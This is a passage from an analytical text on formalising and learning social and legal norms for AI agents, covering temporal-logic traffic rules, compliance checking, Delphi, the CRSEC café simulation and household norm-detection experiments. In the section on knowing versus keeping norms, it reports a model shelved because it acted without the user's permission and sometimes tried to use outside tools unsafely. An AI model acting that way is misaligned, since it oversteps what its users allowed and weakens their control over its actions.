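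The grounding problem therefore explains researchers' reliance on small test worlds better than the lack of a standard notation does, because a simulation automatically supplies correct labels. Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues suggest online games and virtual worlds, real settings that come close to this because software may already log what players do. Elsewhere, engineers can connect a symbolic reasoner to a trained recogniser for images or speech, but any guarantee then depends on the recogniser's accuracy.

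Savarimuthu and colleagues propose using language models to reason about sanctions, but say that one unsolved challenge is turning an agent's perceptions into a prompt. Researchers have since tested whether language models recognise scolding and praise.

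## Traffic law in temporal logic: symbolic norms and recorded driving

Traffic law is a good test of whether symbolic norms work outside small simulated worlds, because a camera above a motorway can measure the distance between two cars, whereas a robot in a park has no reliable way to detect a scolding. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) translated nine rules for German motorways into logic and checked eight of them on recordings of real traffic.

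They started from the German Road Traffic Regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and a legal commentary. They restated each rule in precise everyday language so that lawyers could check it, then listed the facts a program would need and combined these into a formula.

### Formulas about time

The formulas use metric temporal logic, in which a statement is true or false at each moment of a recording. Four operators link one moment to others:

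- **G** *p*: *p* is true from now until the end of the recording.
- **F** *p*: *p* will be true at some later moment.
- **P** *p*: *p* was true at the previous moment.
- **O** *p*: *p* was true at least once before.

An operator can have a time limit. For example, O[0,3] *p* means that *p* was true at least once in the last three seconds. Here O, P and F do not stand for obligation, permission and prohibition.

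Metric temporal logic has no operator for obligation. Each formula describes a lawful drive, and a driver has violated the rule if the recording doesn't fit that description. Chisholm's contradiction can't arise in this form, but the formula also doesn't specify what a driver who has already broken the rule should do next, unless someone has written that into it.

### The safe-distance rule

In Maierhofer and colleagues' restatement, a car that follows others in its lane must keep far enough back to avoid a collision even if they suddenly stop. If another car cuts in and makes the gap too small, the driver has a fixed time to restore it. With that time set to three seconds, the formula is:

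```
G( in_same_lane(ego, other) ∧ in_front_of(ego, other)
   ∧ ¬O[0,3]( cut_in(other, ego) ∧ P(¬cut_in(other, ego)) )
   ⇒ keeps_safe_distance(ego, other) )
```

"Ego" is the car being examined. At every moment, if another car is ahead in the same lane and did not start to cut in during the last three seconds, ego must keep a safe distance from it. The part with P identifies the start of the cut-in, when the other car is cutting in but wasn't a moment earlier.

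Each predicate has a geometric definition. Two cars are in the same lane if they occupy at least one lane in common, so a car that straddles a line is in both lanes. A car is cutting in if it occupies more than one lane, including ego's, and is heading towards ego's side. The safe distance is

*v*²/2*b* − *w*²/2*c* + *vt*

where *v* is ego's speed and *w* the speed of the car in front, *b* and *c* are the hardest braking each can manage, and *t* is ego's reaction time. The first term is the distance ego needs to stop once it brakes. The second is the distance the other car needs, and the third is how far ego travels before its brakes act. Maierhofer and colleagues set *b* to 10 m/s², *c* to 10.5 m/s² and *t* to 0.3 seconds. If both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the safe distance is 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11.1 metres.

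In the invented drive below, a car moves into ego's lane at second 1.

| Second | Ego's speed (m/s) | Other car's speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Gap must exceed (m) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 28 | – | – | rule doesn't apply, other car is in the next lane |
| 1 | 30 | 28 | 12.0 | 16.7 | too close, but excused by the cut-in |
| 2 | 29 | 28 | 10.5 | 13.4 | too close, excused |
| 3 | 28 | 28 | 10.0 | 10.3 | too close, excused |
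| 4 | 27 | 28 | 10.5 | 7.2 | safe |
| 5 | 27 | 28 | 11.5 | 7.2 | safe |
| 6 | 27 | 24 | 10.5 | 17.1 | violation |

Ego slows down and restores a safe distance in time. Between seconds 5 and 6 the other driver brakes and ego doesn't react, so the gap becomes too small, and by then the excuse has expired. Because the formula begins with G, this one moment makes it false for the whole recording.

The verdict depends heavily on the reaction time. A computer may react in 0.3 seconds, but few people do. With a reaction time of one second, the gap at second 5 would have to exceed 26.1 metres, and ego would already be violating the rule.

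### What the recordings showed

The recordings came from highD, a public dataset of vehicles filmed by drones on German highways. Maierhofer and colleagues evaluated more than 2,500 trajectories, each several seconds long.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Don't brake abruptly without reason | 94.93% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.92% |
| Don't impede the traffic flow | 99.79% |
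| Don't stop outside congestion | 100% |
| Don't drive faster than the traffic to your left | 99.17% |
| Don't reverse or make a U-turn | 100% |
| Leave an emergency lane in congestion | 100% |
| All eight | 36.56% |

The ninth rule forbids moving into the rightmost lane when a car ahead is about to enter from a ramp. These recordings contained no ramps, so the rule was tested on an artificial scene, in which one vehicle violated it and two complied.

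The three perfect scores are weak evidence because no vehicle stopped, turned round or got stuck in congestion. They show only that these formulas raised no false alarms. The safe-distance figure would be the same or lower with a reaction time more typical of human drivers. Maierhofer and colleagues didn't compare the program's verdicts with those of police officers or judges, so the evaluation doesn't show whether a court would agree.

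In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) also formalised rules for dual carriageways and tested them on real data from a public dataset. They used linear temporal logic, which can express the order of events but not how long they last.

### Words replaced by numbers

Esterle and colleagues call traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined". To make the rules precise, Maierhofer and colleagues had to replace ordinary words with thresholds, which they describe as user-defined.

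| Expression | Replacement |
|---|---|
| braking "abruptly", with nobody ahead | slowing by more than 2 m/s² |
| "only slightly" faster than the left lane | less than about 20 km/h faster |
| congestion | at least three vehicles ahead in the lane, at 10 km/h or less |
| slow-moving traffic | the same, at 30 km/h or less |
| impeding the traffic flow | driving at least 54 km/h below the speed the road and vehicle allow |
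| wide enough for an emergency lane | at least 7 metres |

They argue that traffic law is imprecise because courts have to decide cases without much evidence, whereas an autonomous car records its surroundings and can apply an exact rule. This argument is reasonable for the words in the table, because each refers to a quantity and the difficulty is choosing a limit. Drivers may dispute whether 2 m/s² is the right limit for "abruptly", but any fixed limit gives a clear answer in every case.

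"Without reason", by contrast, doesn't refer to a quantity, and no one can list in advance every good reason to brake. This is the open texture of ordinary and legal words. The restated rule allows for an obstacle in front of the car, but the formula considers only other vehicles, so a driver who brakes hard for a deer on an empty motorway violates the formula. A programmer could add exceptions for animals, lost mattresses, floodwater and smoke, but would have to think of each one in advance. A court doesn't need such a list, because a judge can decide that smoke was a good reason when a case first raises it.

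More evidence wouldn't help either, because even with a perfect recording of the deer, someone would still have to decide whether deer count. Open texture therefore limits symbolic norms even where grounding is easy, and gives engineers a reason to choose settings where surprises are rare. In Maierhofer and colleagues' model, for example, German motorways have no intersections, and the two directions of traffic are physically separated.

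Translation can also introduce plain mistakes. The printed definition of unnecessary braking connects "the car is slowing down" to the remaining conditions with "implies". As with Chisholm's sentences, such a conditional is true whenever its if-part is false, so read literally, the definition counts every car that is *not* slowing down as braking unnecessarily. A lawyer who checked only the restatement in everyday language would not have noticed the mistake. The software presumably used "and", since about 95% of the vehicles passed.

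### At the intersection

Two years later, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff moved on to intersections, which have more rules and more kinds of road user. They formalised five rules, covering stop signs, traffic lights, priority signs, left turns and giving way to the right. To keep the task manageable, they left out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and signals from police officers, and assumed the driver has a clear view.

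Several of these rules forbid drivers to "endanger" somebody. In the formula, the ego car avoids endangering a car whose path it crosses if it doesn't make that car brake at 1 m/s² or more within 15 metres, and if the two cars don't occupy the shared area too soon after each other. The minimum interval is 1 second if the ego car goes first and 0.5 seconds if it goes second.

Stopping at a stop sign also needed a definition. A car must be practically motionless, less than a metre before the line, for three seconds, a duration that engineers chose. At two German intersections from another public dataset, inD, about 90% of vehicles complied. But that figure includes vehicles that never passed a stop sign, which were the majority, so at least a fifth of those that did pass one must have broken the rule. Many of the violators rolled slowly over the line, and some stopped on it or just after it.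 An agent that learned norms from this behaviour might conclude that drivers only have to slow down, whereas the formula follows the written law.

For traffic lights, Maierhofer and colleagues used a simulator with randomly behaving vehicles. About 18% of the vehicles violated the rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late. Maierhofer and colleagues also built scenes by hand to cover situations missing from the other data. The test on real traffic is therefore narrower than a reader might expect from the list of rules.

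### A phone company's complaints procedure

Researchers have also applied symbolic norms to business procedures. Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, described Regorous, a program that checks whether a company's procedures comply with regulations before the company uses them. Researchers used it to check six complaints procedures against Section 8 of Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code, according to the review *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024).

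Regorous works from a flow chart of a procedure, which determines every sequence in which staff could carry out the steps. A person annotates each step with formulas that describe its effects. For each sequence, the program works out which obligations are in force at each step and whether the procedure fulfils them.

Unlike the traffic formulas, these rules contain explicit obligations of several types. A phone company must immediately acknowledge a complaint made by telephone, and must acknowledge one made by email within two working days. It must also not undertake credit management, such as chasing a debt, over a disputed amount while the complaint is under investigation. One lapse violates this prohibition, whereas a single acknowledgement at any time before the deadline fulfils the duty to acknowledge.

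If the company misses the deadline, it has violated the code but must still acknowledge the complaint. Governatori calls an obligation that remains in force after being violated "perdurant". The payment rules for the fish auction lacked this feature, so the buyer's debt ended at the deadline. Regorous also handles compensation. If a rule specifies what a company must do after a violation, a procedure that includes that step still counts as compliant.

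Governatori, Hashmi and colleagues (2016), in *Semantic Business Process Regulatory Compliance Checking Using LegalRuleML*, tried an extended version with a phone company that had between 50,000 and 100,000 customers. One clause of the code stops a company from cancelling a customer's service "only because" the customer took an unresolved complaint to an outside body. They translated it as:

```
¬resolution, complaint, externalDisputeResolution
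    ⇒ [OM] ¬terminateService
```

[OM] marks an obligation that must hold throughout a period. The translation drops "only because", so under the translated rule the company may not cut off a customer during a dispute even if the customer has stopped paying for something unrelated. Because the rules are defeasible, a programmer could add an exception for unpaid bills. But the clause is about the company's reason for acting, and a flow chart of tasks doesn't normally include reasons.

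The code also requires companies to resolve complaints in a "fair manner", which a program can check only if someone has already labelled a step as fair. But if a company is unsure whether a call counts as a complaint, the code requires it to ask the customer and rely on the answer. This settles doubtful cases as they arise, without a complete definition of "complaint".

Regulations also change. Governatori and colleagues found that most provisions were the same in the 2012 and 2016 versions of the code, so they linked each rule to the clauses it came from and reused the shared rules. In March 2026, the Australian regulator rejected the industry's code and decided to replace it with its own standard, according to the internet industry association IAA (2026). Anyone who maintains a formal version will have to compare the texts again.

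Like the fish auction, the traffic and telecommunications projects count against the strong claim that symbolic norms can work only in toy worlds. But authorities had already written the rules down, and each domain was narrow enough for a small team to list the relevant facts. Motorway driving could also be measured reliably. Regorous relies on people's annotations instead, so its guarantee covers only the written procedure, not how staff treat callers.

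### Translating traffic rules with a language model

Language models could most obviously help the symbolic approach by reducing the effort of translating rules into logic. In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) gave models a traffic rule in English and asked for a formula in metric temporal logic. The prompt contained a list of operators and two translated examples, each with step-by-step reasoning. They also supplied a list of permitted predicates, because the model otherwise wrote "overtake" in one run and "overtaking" in another.

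They tested this on 50 rules from German law and the Vienna Convention. Each model translated every rule five times, and they scored the majority answer. GPT-4 translated 72.91% of the rules correctly, and 43.75% when the examples came without reasoning. GPT-3.5 reached 66.66%, and Bloomz, the weakest of the five models, reached 22.91%. The method was right half the time on six rules for ships.

These models date from 2023, and current ones may make fewer mistakes. The types of mistake are more informative than the rate. All of GPT-4's formulas were grammatical, so a syntax checker would have accepted them. Across the models, the most common errors were wrong logical connectives, followed by wrong predicates. One rule begins "At roundabouts and crossroads", which means that it applies at either, but only the GPT models translated this "and" as "or". Even a sound solver would reach the wrong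 verdict from a formula with the wrong connective. Manas and colleagues therefore present the system as an assistant whose drafts a person should check.

Their reference answers raise a similar problem. The roundabout rule obliges drivers to give way to pedestrians and cyclists unless traffic sign 205 indicates otherwise, and the reference formula lifts this obligation wherever the driver is at that sign. But according to Maierhofer and colleagues, sign 205 tells drivers to give way, so the formula removes a duty to yield where the sign imposes one. A model that reproduced the formula would score a point for matching the reference, even though the formula looks legally wrong.

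Manas and colleagues also dealt with open texture before giving the text to the model. German law requires drivers to go slowly enough to keep the vehicle under control. The researchers replaced this requirement with a phrase about staying below the maximum speed limit, although a driver on ice can lose control well below the limit. They also merged rules that refer to each other, assumed that sensors detect objects correctly, and wrote functions by hand to connect the predicates to driving data. People decided what the words meant, and the language model only translated precise English into symbols.

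### Norms that aren't in the traffic code

Some driving norms have no legal text to translate. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) gives the example of flashing headlights, which can mean "go ahead" in one driving culture and "I'm going first" in another. Language models may have learned such conventions from their training text. Wang and others (2024) tried using models such as GPT-4 to make driving decisions directly, at intersections and in platooning, where vehicles travel in a close convoy. Chowdhury and colleagues cite this work as an example of norm-following behaviour.

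*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a more recent test, in which five language models, including GPT-5.4-Mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did a task where a pedestrian and a vehicle have to work out who goes first. The models generally struggled to coordinate with people. Telling them to infer the other party's intention before acting brought no significant improvement, and the probability of a collision stayed above the human baseline. Several were the lighter versions in their families, so larger models might do better. The driving survey also leaves open whether prompts about local customs would change behaviour on real roads, especially where those customs rarely appear in the training data.

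## The childcare robot: a proposal to give agents norms through a language model

In their 2024 proposal, Savarimuthu and colleagues use the example of a toddler asking a childcare robot for scissors to show how a language model could give an agent norms that no programmer has encoded.

### Rosie and the scissors

A robot called Rosie is looking after a boy under three in his home. He asks it for large scissors so he can cut up some paper and colour the pieces. Rosie has some general norms in memory, but not every specific norm that follows from them, so it asks a language model with extra training on childcare scenarios whether fetching the scissors would violate any norm. The model replies that it would violate two. Rosie then asks for an alternative that violates neither and still lets the boy cut his paper. The model suggests safety scissors, if his mother agrees. Rosie tells the boy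 this, and its planning software has to turn the sentence into actions: ask the mother, fetch the scissors and hand them over. Rosie also stores the two specific norms so that it can apply them later without consulting the model.

A symbolic program could reach the same answer if somebody had written rules about sharp objects, ages and parental consent. But Rosie's programmer need not have thought of scissors or known that safety scissors cut paper. The mother, however, has no list of the steps behind the verdict to check and dispute, as the fish buyer's owner did.

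Rosie is a hypothetical robot used to illustrate the proposal. Its design comes from a survey of language-model agents by Wang and others, which describes four modules. A profile module holds the agent's role and personality, a memory module records its experiences, a planning module breaks tasks into steps, and an action module carries them out. Savarimuthu and colleagues propose adding three abilities to these modules.

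| Ability | Question | Where it sits | In Rosie's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm discovery | Which norms exist in this society? | the model's training; planning and memory for new norms | general norms about children |
| Norm reasoning | Which norm applies now, and would this break it? | planning | two norms rule out the large scissors |
| Norm conformance | Which action complies? | action | ask the mother, then fetch safety scissors |

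To discover norms, a developer can ask a general model which norms exist, or fine-tune it (train it further) on examples from one domain or culture. Fine-tuning produces a fixed set of norms, but norms change. Savarimuthu and colleagues therefore want the planning module to detect sanctions, such as scolding, and infer the norm behind them, as the agents in the simulated park did. The memory module would store the norm, so developers would not have to retrain the model for each new one.

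The proposal includes several kinds of prompt for reasoning. Rosie could describe the situation and ask which norm applies, state a norm and ask whether it applies, or ask a series of questions that build on one another. For conformance, the software could have the model choose from a set of compliant actions.

Storing the answers saves time, but it raises the problem that IRON had with ambulances and fire engines. If Rosie stores "no large scissors for this boy", the norm won't cover a kitchen knife, and it will still be stored when he is eight. If Rosie stores "nothing dangerous for small children", it will need the model again to decide what is dangerous. The proposal mentions vector databases as a form of memory. These retrieve texts similar in meaning to a query, so a request for "the big shears" might bring up the scissors norm, but a norm can be similar to a request without applying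 to it. Rosie would also keep following a mistaken answer once it was stored, without any further check.

### Norms collected from the crowd

By 2024, language researchers had spent several years collecting norms in plain English. For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) gave online workers 104,000 one-sentence situations. More than half were post titles from two Reddit forums where people confess things or ask whether they behaved badly. As if explaining the basics of good conduct to a five-year-old, the workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about these situations, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am".

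These rules can conflict. Someone who wants to call the police on their neighbours is expected to report crimes but also to be on good terms with neighbours. Standard deontic logic would have to exclude one of these obligations, whereas Forbes and colleagues recorded both and added labels such as legality, cultural pressure and how many people would probably agree. They then trained models to write rules with requested labels for new situations. People judged how well the rules fitted those labels, and the scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.91 out of 1, depending on the label.

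A year later, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, combined this collection with others to train Delphi, a model that returns a short verdict on any situation typed into it. It labels killing a bear "wrong", killing a bear to save a child "ok", and killing a bear to please a child "wrong". No one wrote rules for these cases. On examples held back from training, Delphi gave the correct judgement 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, then one of the best general models.

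The comparison somewhat favours Delphi, because it was trained on judgements from the same sources as the test and GPT-3 was not. Answers counted as correct if they agreed with the crowd. The 1.7 million training judgements are also less varied than their number suggests, because Jiang and colleagues included many actions several times, as statements and as questions, with and without background.

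Whether an act is acceptable often depends on who does it and where. To capture this in *NormBank*, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) reversed the usual procedure. They gave workers a behaviour and a setting, and asked for circumstances in which the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. For example, a customer in a café may drink coffee, but a barista on duty may not. People may normally drink soda while working, and a waiter may normally drink soda, but a waiter may not drink soda while working, so a program can't just combine separate rules about waiters and about work. The defeasible logics discussed with Chisholm's sentences could represent this as an exception, but somebody would have to write each exception by hand, and NormBank has 155,000 norms.

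When other people checked a sample of the crowd's annotations, a majority judged only about half of them fully correct. Ziems and colleagues trace the disagreements to differences in background. One worker, probably familiar with a Cambodian New Year custom, marked honouring one's ancestors on that day as normal, and another who didn't know the custom marked it as unexpected. In such a case, a majority vote can count the better-informed answer as wrong.

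### Is a description of opinion a moral judgement?

Talat, Blix and colleagues soon criticised Delphi strongly in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), objecting to the whole project of training a model to output moral judgements. Some of their objections concern the data. They argued that some of Delphi's verdicts are health advice or religious rules rather than moral judgements, such as "bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy and "you shouldn't" for a Mormon who drinks coffee. They also noted that the annotators, as far as their backgrounds were recorded, were mostly white and North American.

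Talat and colleagues' main argument would apply even to perfect data. Jiang and colleagues called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics, which records what people think is right. But a system that answers "it's wrong" about a new case tells its user what ought to be done. Conflicting answers are useful in a survey of opinion but not in a guide to conduct. Delphi combines many answers into one by something like averaging. Averaging works for guessing the weight of an ox because there is a true figure to check against, and the average of many guesses at a country fair came close to it. An average of moral opinions favours whatever the majority believes, and Talat and colleagues point out that majorities have believed in slavery and, in parts of Europe, still hold prejudices against Roma people. Societies correct such views through dissent and debate, but nobody can debate with Delphi, and no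 one in particular is responsible for its verdicts.

They published a later version of the criticism in 2022. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), which examines Delphi's moral philosophy, summarises that version as an objection to training methods that encode values without making them explicit and so mix several conflicting views.

In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues insist that they only describe moral common sense, and that prescriptive conclusions would need further arguments. They take their method from the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for patterns in the judgements of many people. They accept that a crowd's prejudices will pass into the model, and agree with Rawls's later view that principles of justice must correct common opinion. They also argue that software already makes decisions with moral consequences, for example when it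 screens job applications, so leaving morality out of AI is not a neutral choice.

This answer works for Delphi as an opinion survey, but not once somebody connects it to an agent. Jiang and colleagues mention a follow-up study, co-written by Jiang, that used Delphi to align agents in text-based games with social norms, and Savarimuthu and colleagues cite that study as an example of norm conformance. The opinions of American crowdworkers then limit what an agent may do, so Delphi no longer just describes them. Rosie, for example, would act on those opinions by withholding scissors from a toddler.

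Norms written by programmers also express the values of a few people. But when an auction house writes down its rules, a buyer can complain about a particular clause and the house can change it. Talat and colleagues want that kind of accountability. They suggest that engineers build in safety directly, as carmakers do with seat belts, which protect people without any understanding of ethics.

### A café where norms spread by conversation

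Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, implemented much of what Savarimuthu and colleagues proposed. Their architecture, CRSEC, is named after its parts: creation and representation, spreading, evaluation, and compliance. They tested it in Smallville, a simulated town where a language model generates the thoughts, conversations and plans of each inhabitant.

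Each agent keeps a private database of norms. An entry consists of a sentence such as "no smoking indoors", an importance score from 1 to 100, a type, and two switches that show whether the norm is active and valid. The type is "injunctive" for what people ought to do and "descriptive" for what most people do. A norm then passes through these stages:

1. **Creation.** A few agents, the norm entrepreneurs, start with norms that the model derives from their descriptions.
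2. **Spreading.** When an agent observes behaviour that conflicts with its norms, it may start a conversation about it. Entrepreneurs always do, while the others decide according to their personality. The listener's model then extracts any norm from the conversation. Agents can also pick up norms by watching.
3. **Evaluation.** The model checks that the new norm matches the conversation or thought it came from, isn't a duplicate, has the right type and doesn't conflict with the agent's existing norms. Only then does the norm become active. When an agent has accumulated many norms, the model merges related ones into a broader norm, an idea that Ren and colleagues took from the work on IRON and its successors.
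4. **Compliance.** The software includes the active norms in the prompts that generate the agent's plans, and again in those that generate its actions.

The conflict check favours the norm an agent adopted first. An agent that already holds "don't tip" should reject "tip after meals", however many other agents have adopted it. This is the opposite of *lex posterior*, which favours the later norm.

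Ren and colleagues placed ten agents, three of them entrepreneurs, in a café for two simulated days, and repeated this five times with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All three entrepreneurs opposed indoor smoking and noise, and two favoured tipping. The ten agents were evenly split on tipping. By the end of the second day, every agent in every run had adopted the norms against indoor smoking and noise, and followed them. Tipping also became established each time, but more slowly. Conflicts rose at first, as agents with different preferences met, and then almost disappeared.

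For example, at nine in the morning, another customer told Carlos, a smoker, about the harm his smoke was doing. He apologised and put out his cigarette, but smoked in the café again 12 minutes later. An entrepreneur told him that smoking there was forbidden, and at 9:17 the norm passed the checks and entered his database. The next day he planned his smoking around the norm and reminded another agent who broke it.

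The agents in the park and restaurant simulations had to guess which action had caused a sanction. Carlos's model could get both the disapproval and the reason for it from what people said to him. This is easier in Smallville than it would be in a real café, because agents perceive everything as text and have no tone of voice to interpret. Ren and colleagues list sanctions as a topic for later work, though the reproaches to Carlos would have counted as sanctions in the park simulation. They class tipping as a descriptive norm, whereas Savarimuthu's restaurant simulation treated it as an obligation that waiters enforced.

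The results don't show that the agents could establish just any norm. GPT-4's training text contains many objections to smoking in cafés, so the agents may have needed little persuasion, and the software then reminded each agent of its norms before it acted. Tipping is a better test because views on it were evenly split. Ren and colleagues attribute the outcome to the two entrepreneurs who supported tipping, but a model trained largely on American text might favour tipping anyway. Runs in which most entrepreneurs opposed tipping would help to separate these explanations.

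Thirty people also watched replays of the agents' lives and rated samples of the model's output, giving an average of 5.63 out of 7. They gave their lowest ratings, just above 5, to learning by observation and to the checks on new norms. The model had scored the importance of most norms between 80 and 100, so the scores are of little help in choosing between norms that conflict.

### The five challenges in 2026

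Savarimuthu and colleagues ended their proposal with five challenges and expected progress on most of those that concern the models themselves. Some of the five have eased more than others.

**Architecture.** An agent's software has to turn perceptions into prompts and the model's sentences into actions. Developers have largely solved the problem of turning sentences into actions for software agents. For example, OpenAI's unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra could complete difficult tasks from start to finish and use external tools, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. A robot in a nursery still has to work out which object is the large pair of scissors and whether the mother's "hm" means yes.

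**Limits of the models.** In 2024, the concern was that language models invented facts and reasoned far less well than people. Newer models have since replaced the ones that raised this concern, but they can still struggle with social behaviour. Those in the 2026 pedestrian experiment did, although several were lighter versions.

Each run of CRSEC cost more than $500, or at least $25 per agent per simulated day, and took about seven days, which is slower than real time. Rosie would need fewer calls to a model than ten agents that constantly observe and talk to each other, and fewer still if it stored its answers. Lighter models reduce the cost further, but the pedestrian experiment is a reason to test them on norms first. Most researchers still lack the resources to train a large model from scratch, as they did in 2024.

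Savarimuthu and colleagues expected culture-specific data to be especially hard to obtain. Social Chemistry 101 covers English-speaking North America, and NormBank's workers all lived in the United States. Ren and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2023 in which language models had an inadequate grasp of culture-specific norms.

Newer evidence gives little reason to think that larger models have removed the difficulty. The debating community in *Reading the Room* has invented norms, which makes it resemble an unfamiliar culture, and the agents there couldn't tell its rules from its habits. In Rosie's case, norms about scissors safety probably vary less between families than norms about the choice of books and games, which Savarimuthu and colleagues give as an example of culture-specific norms. A model could therefore judge scissors safety correctly and still read the boy a story that his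 parents find offensive.

The ethical concerns on the 2024 list include privacy, transparency, bias and the criticism by Talat and colleagues. Improving the models doesn't settle who is entitled to decide Rosie's norms. Storing norms as sentences, as CRSEC does, might help a little, because parents could read the list, delete entries or add their own, though the model would still determine how the norms apply.

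### Knowing a norm and keeping it

Delphi's 92.8% measures how well a model recognises what people approve of, not whether an agent built on the model will act accordingly. In BOID, the programmer's ranking determines whether obligations override desires, and anyone can inspect it. A language-model agent typically has no such ranking. Its norm is a sentence in the prompt, alongside the goal and other text, and how much that sentence affects the output depends on the model's training. CRSEC puts the norms into the prompts for both plans and actions, which makes compliance more likely but can't guarantee it, and the perfect compliance in the café was observed over only five runs.

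In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. One problem was that the model went ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Rosie would do the same if it fetched the scissors without asking the boy's mother. "Ask before you exceed your instructions" is a common norm, and a model this capable could almost certainly have stated it, so teaching it more norms would probably not have solved the problem.

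Stricter compliance can also make an agent less useful. If Rosie asked the mother about every crayon, it would not help her much. In an interview that Mint quotes, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the company has to find a line between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. Shoham and Tennenholtz faced a similar trade-off when they designed laws for their robots.

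For the few norms that matter most, a designer could put the check outside the model, as the auction software did with its message filters. Rosie's action module could require the mother to press a button before Rosie picked up any sharp object. This would be closer to Talat and colleagues' seat belt than to moral reasoning, and it would work even if the model's answer was wrong. But somebody would have to list the sharp objects, and Rosie's camera would have to recognise a vegetable peeler as one of them.

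## Eighty household stories: violation detection by language models

He and colleagues ran a pilot study alongside the proposal about Rosie. They gave three language models written logs of events in a family home and asked, for each of ten household norms, whether anyone had broken it. The best model agreed with human annotators 86% of the time. But the annotators found no violation in about four cases out of five, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored almost 80%.

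### The family and the story generator

The family consists of Emily and Peter and their children, Alexander (five) and Ann (seven). A program generated 80 stories about them from a grammar, a set of rules for combining people and objects with a few actions, such as entering a room or moving an object. Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues originally wrote the grammar for *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018), to test whether a program could keep track of mistaken beliefs. In one of their stories, Sally leaves the kitchen, Anne moves the milk from the fridge to the pantry, and the program has to work out where Sally will look for it.

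He and colleagues made three changes. They interleaved the actions of different people, because an agent in a real home would see them mixed together. The original's only random event was a ringing phone, and they added a whistling kettle and a meowing cat. They also varied the number of tasks in a story from one to four, where a task is a short episode that usually involves two people. They produced 20 stories of each size, with 6 to 30 events per story.

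Each prompt contained one story and all ten norms, with no worked examples. For each norm, the model had to answer "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined" and explain why. The models couldn't infer a character's sex from the name, so the researchers also had to state who was the husband and who was the wife.

Nine computer science students and recent graduates labelled the stories. Three of them judged each story, and the majority answer counted as correct. They had the same three options as the models but chose only "yes" or "no", so He and colleagues counted a model's "cannot be determined" as "no". Agreement among the annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.68, where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement.

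### Scores by norm

The models were ChatGPT-4, Mixtral (8x7B) and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Citric acid is sixth in the paper's list of norms, but the category averages come out right only if it is last in the paper's table of accuracies. For instance, ChatGPT-4's 94.06% on role-based norms is the average of columns six to nine, not seven to ten. The table below corrects for this by treating the paper's last column as citric acid, and assumes that the other norms kept their order.

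| Norm | Type | ChatGPT-4 | Mixtral | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't enter an occupied bathroom | prohibition | 100% | 97.5% | 43.75% |
| Keep fruit and vegetables, except bananas, in the refrigerator | obligation | 62.5% | 28.75% | 21.25% |
| Wait until the staircase is free | obligation | 96.25% | 90% | 92.5% |
| Keep sharp objects out of children's reach | obligation | 87.5% | 85% | 37.5% |
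| If the phone rings, the closest person must pick it up | obligation | 70% | 68.75% | 70% |
| No fruit or vegetables containing citric acid in the house | prohibition | 71.25% | 51.25% | 51.25% |
| Children must not enter crawl spaces | prohibition, role-based | 92.5% | 93.75% | 58.75% |
| Knock before entering a couple's bedroom | prohibition, role-based | 93.75% | 96.25% | 95% |
| Supervise children in the workshop | obligation, role-based | 96.25% | 96.25% | 17.5% |
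| Don't disturb the father in his study | prohibition, role-based | 93.75% | 97.5% | 93.75% |
| **All ten** | | **86%** | **81%** | **58%** |

The three models averaged 82% on prohibitions and 68% on obligations. They averaged 85% on the four role-based norms, which mention a child, a father or a couple, and 68% on the six generic ones. He et al. suggest that people state prohibitions more often than obligations, so prohibitions may be more common in the models' training data.

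They did not test this explanation, and ten norms are too few to support it. ChatGPT-4 scores lower on obligations only because of the refrigerator and phone norms. Without them, it averages 93% on obligations and 90% on prohibitions. Its gap between role-based and generic norms also disappears without the refrigerator, phone and citric acid norms, which account for 77 of its 109 errors.

The labels also depend partly on wording. "Wait until the staircase is free" counts as an obligation, although it requires much the same behaviour as the prohibition on entering an occupied bathroom.

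### How many violations there were

He and colleagues published confusion matrices for the best and worst models, showing missed violations and false alarms separately. ChatGPT-4 missed 51% of the violations the annotators had found and raised a false alarm in 4% of the remaining cases. Llama 2 missed 81% and raised false alarms in 31.8%.

These rates are enough to work out how common violations were. Each model made 800 judgements, one for each norm in each story. Let *v* be the share in which the annotators found a violation. A model's overall error rate is its miss rate times *v* plus its false-alarm rate times (1 − *v*). From the scores by norm, the error rate is 13.63% for ChatGPT-4 and 41.88% for Llama 2, so:

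- **ChatGPT-4:** 0.51*v* + 0.04(1 − *v*) = 0.1363, which gives *v* = 0.0963 / 0.47 ≈ 0.205.
- **Llama 2:** 0.81*v* + 0.318(1 − *v*) = 0.4188, which gives *v* = 0.1008 / 0.492 ≈ 0.205.

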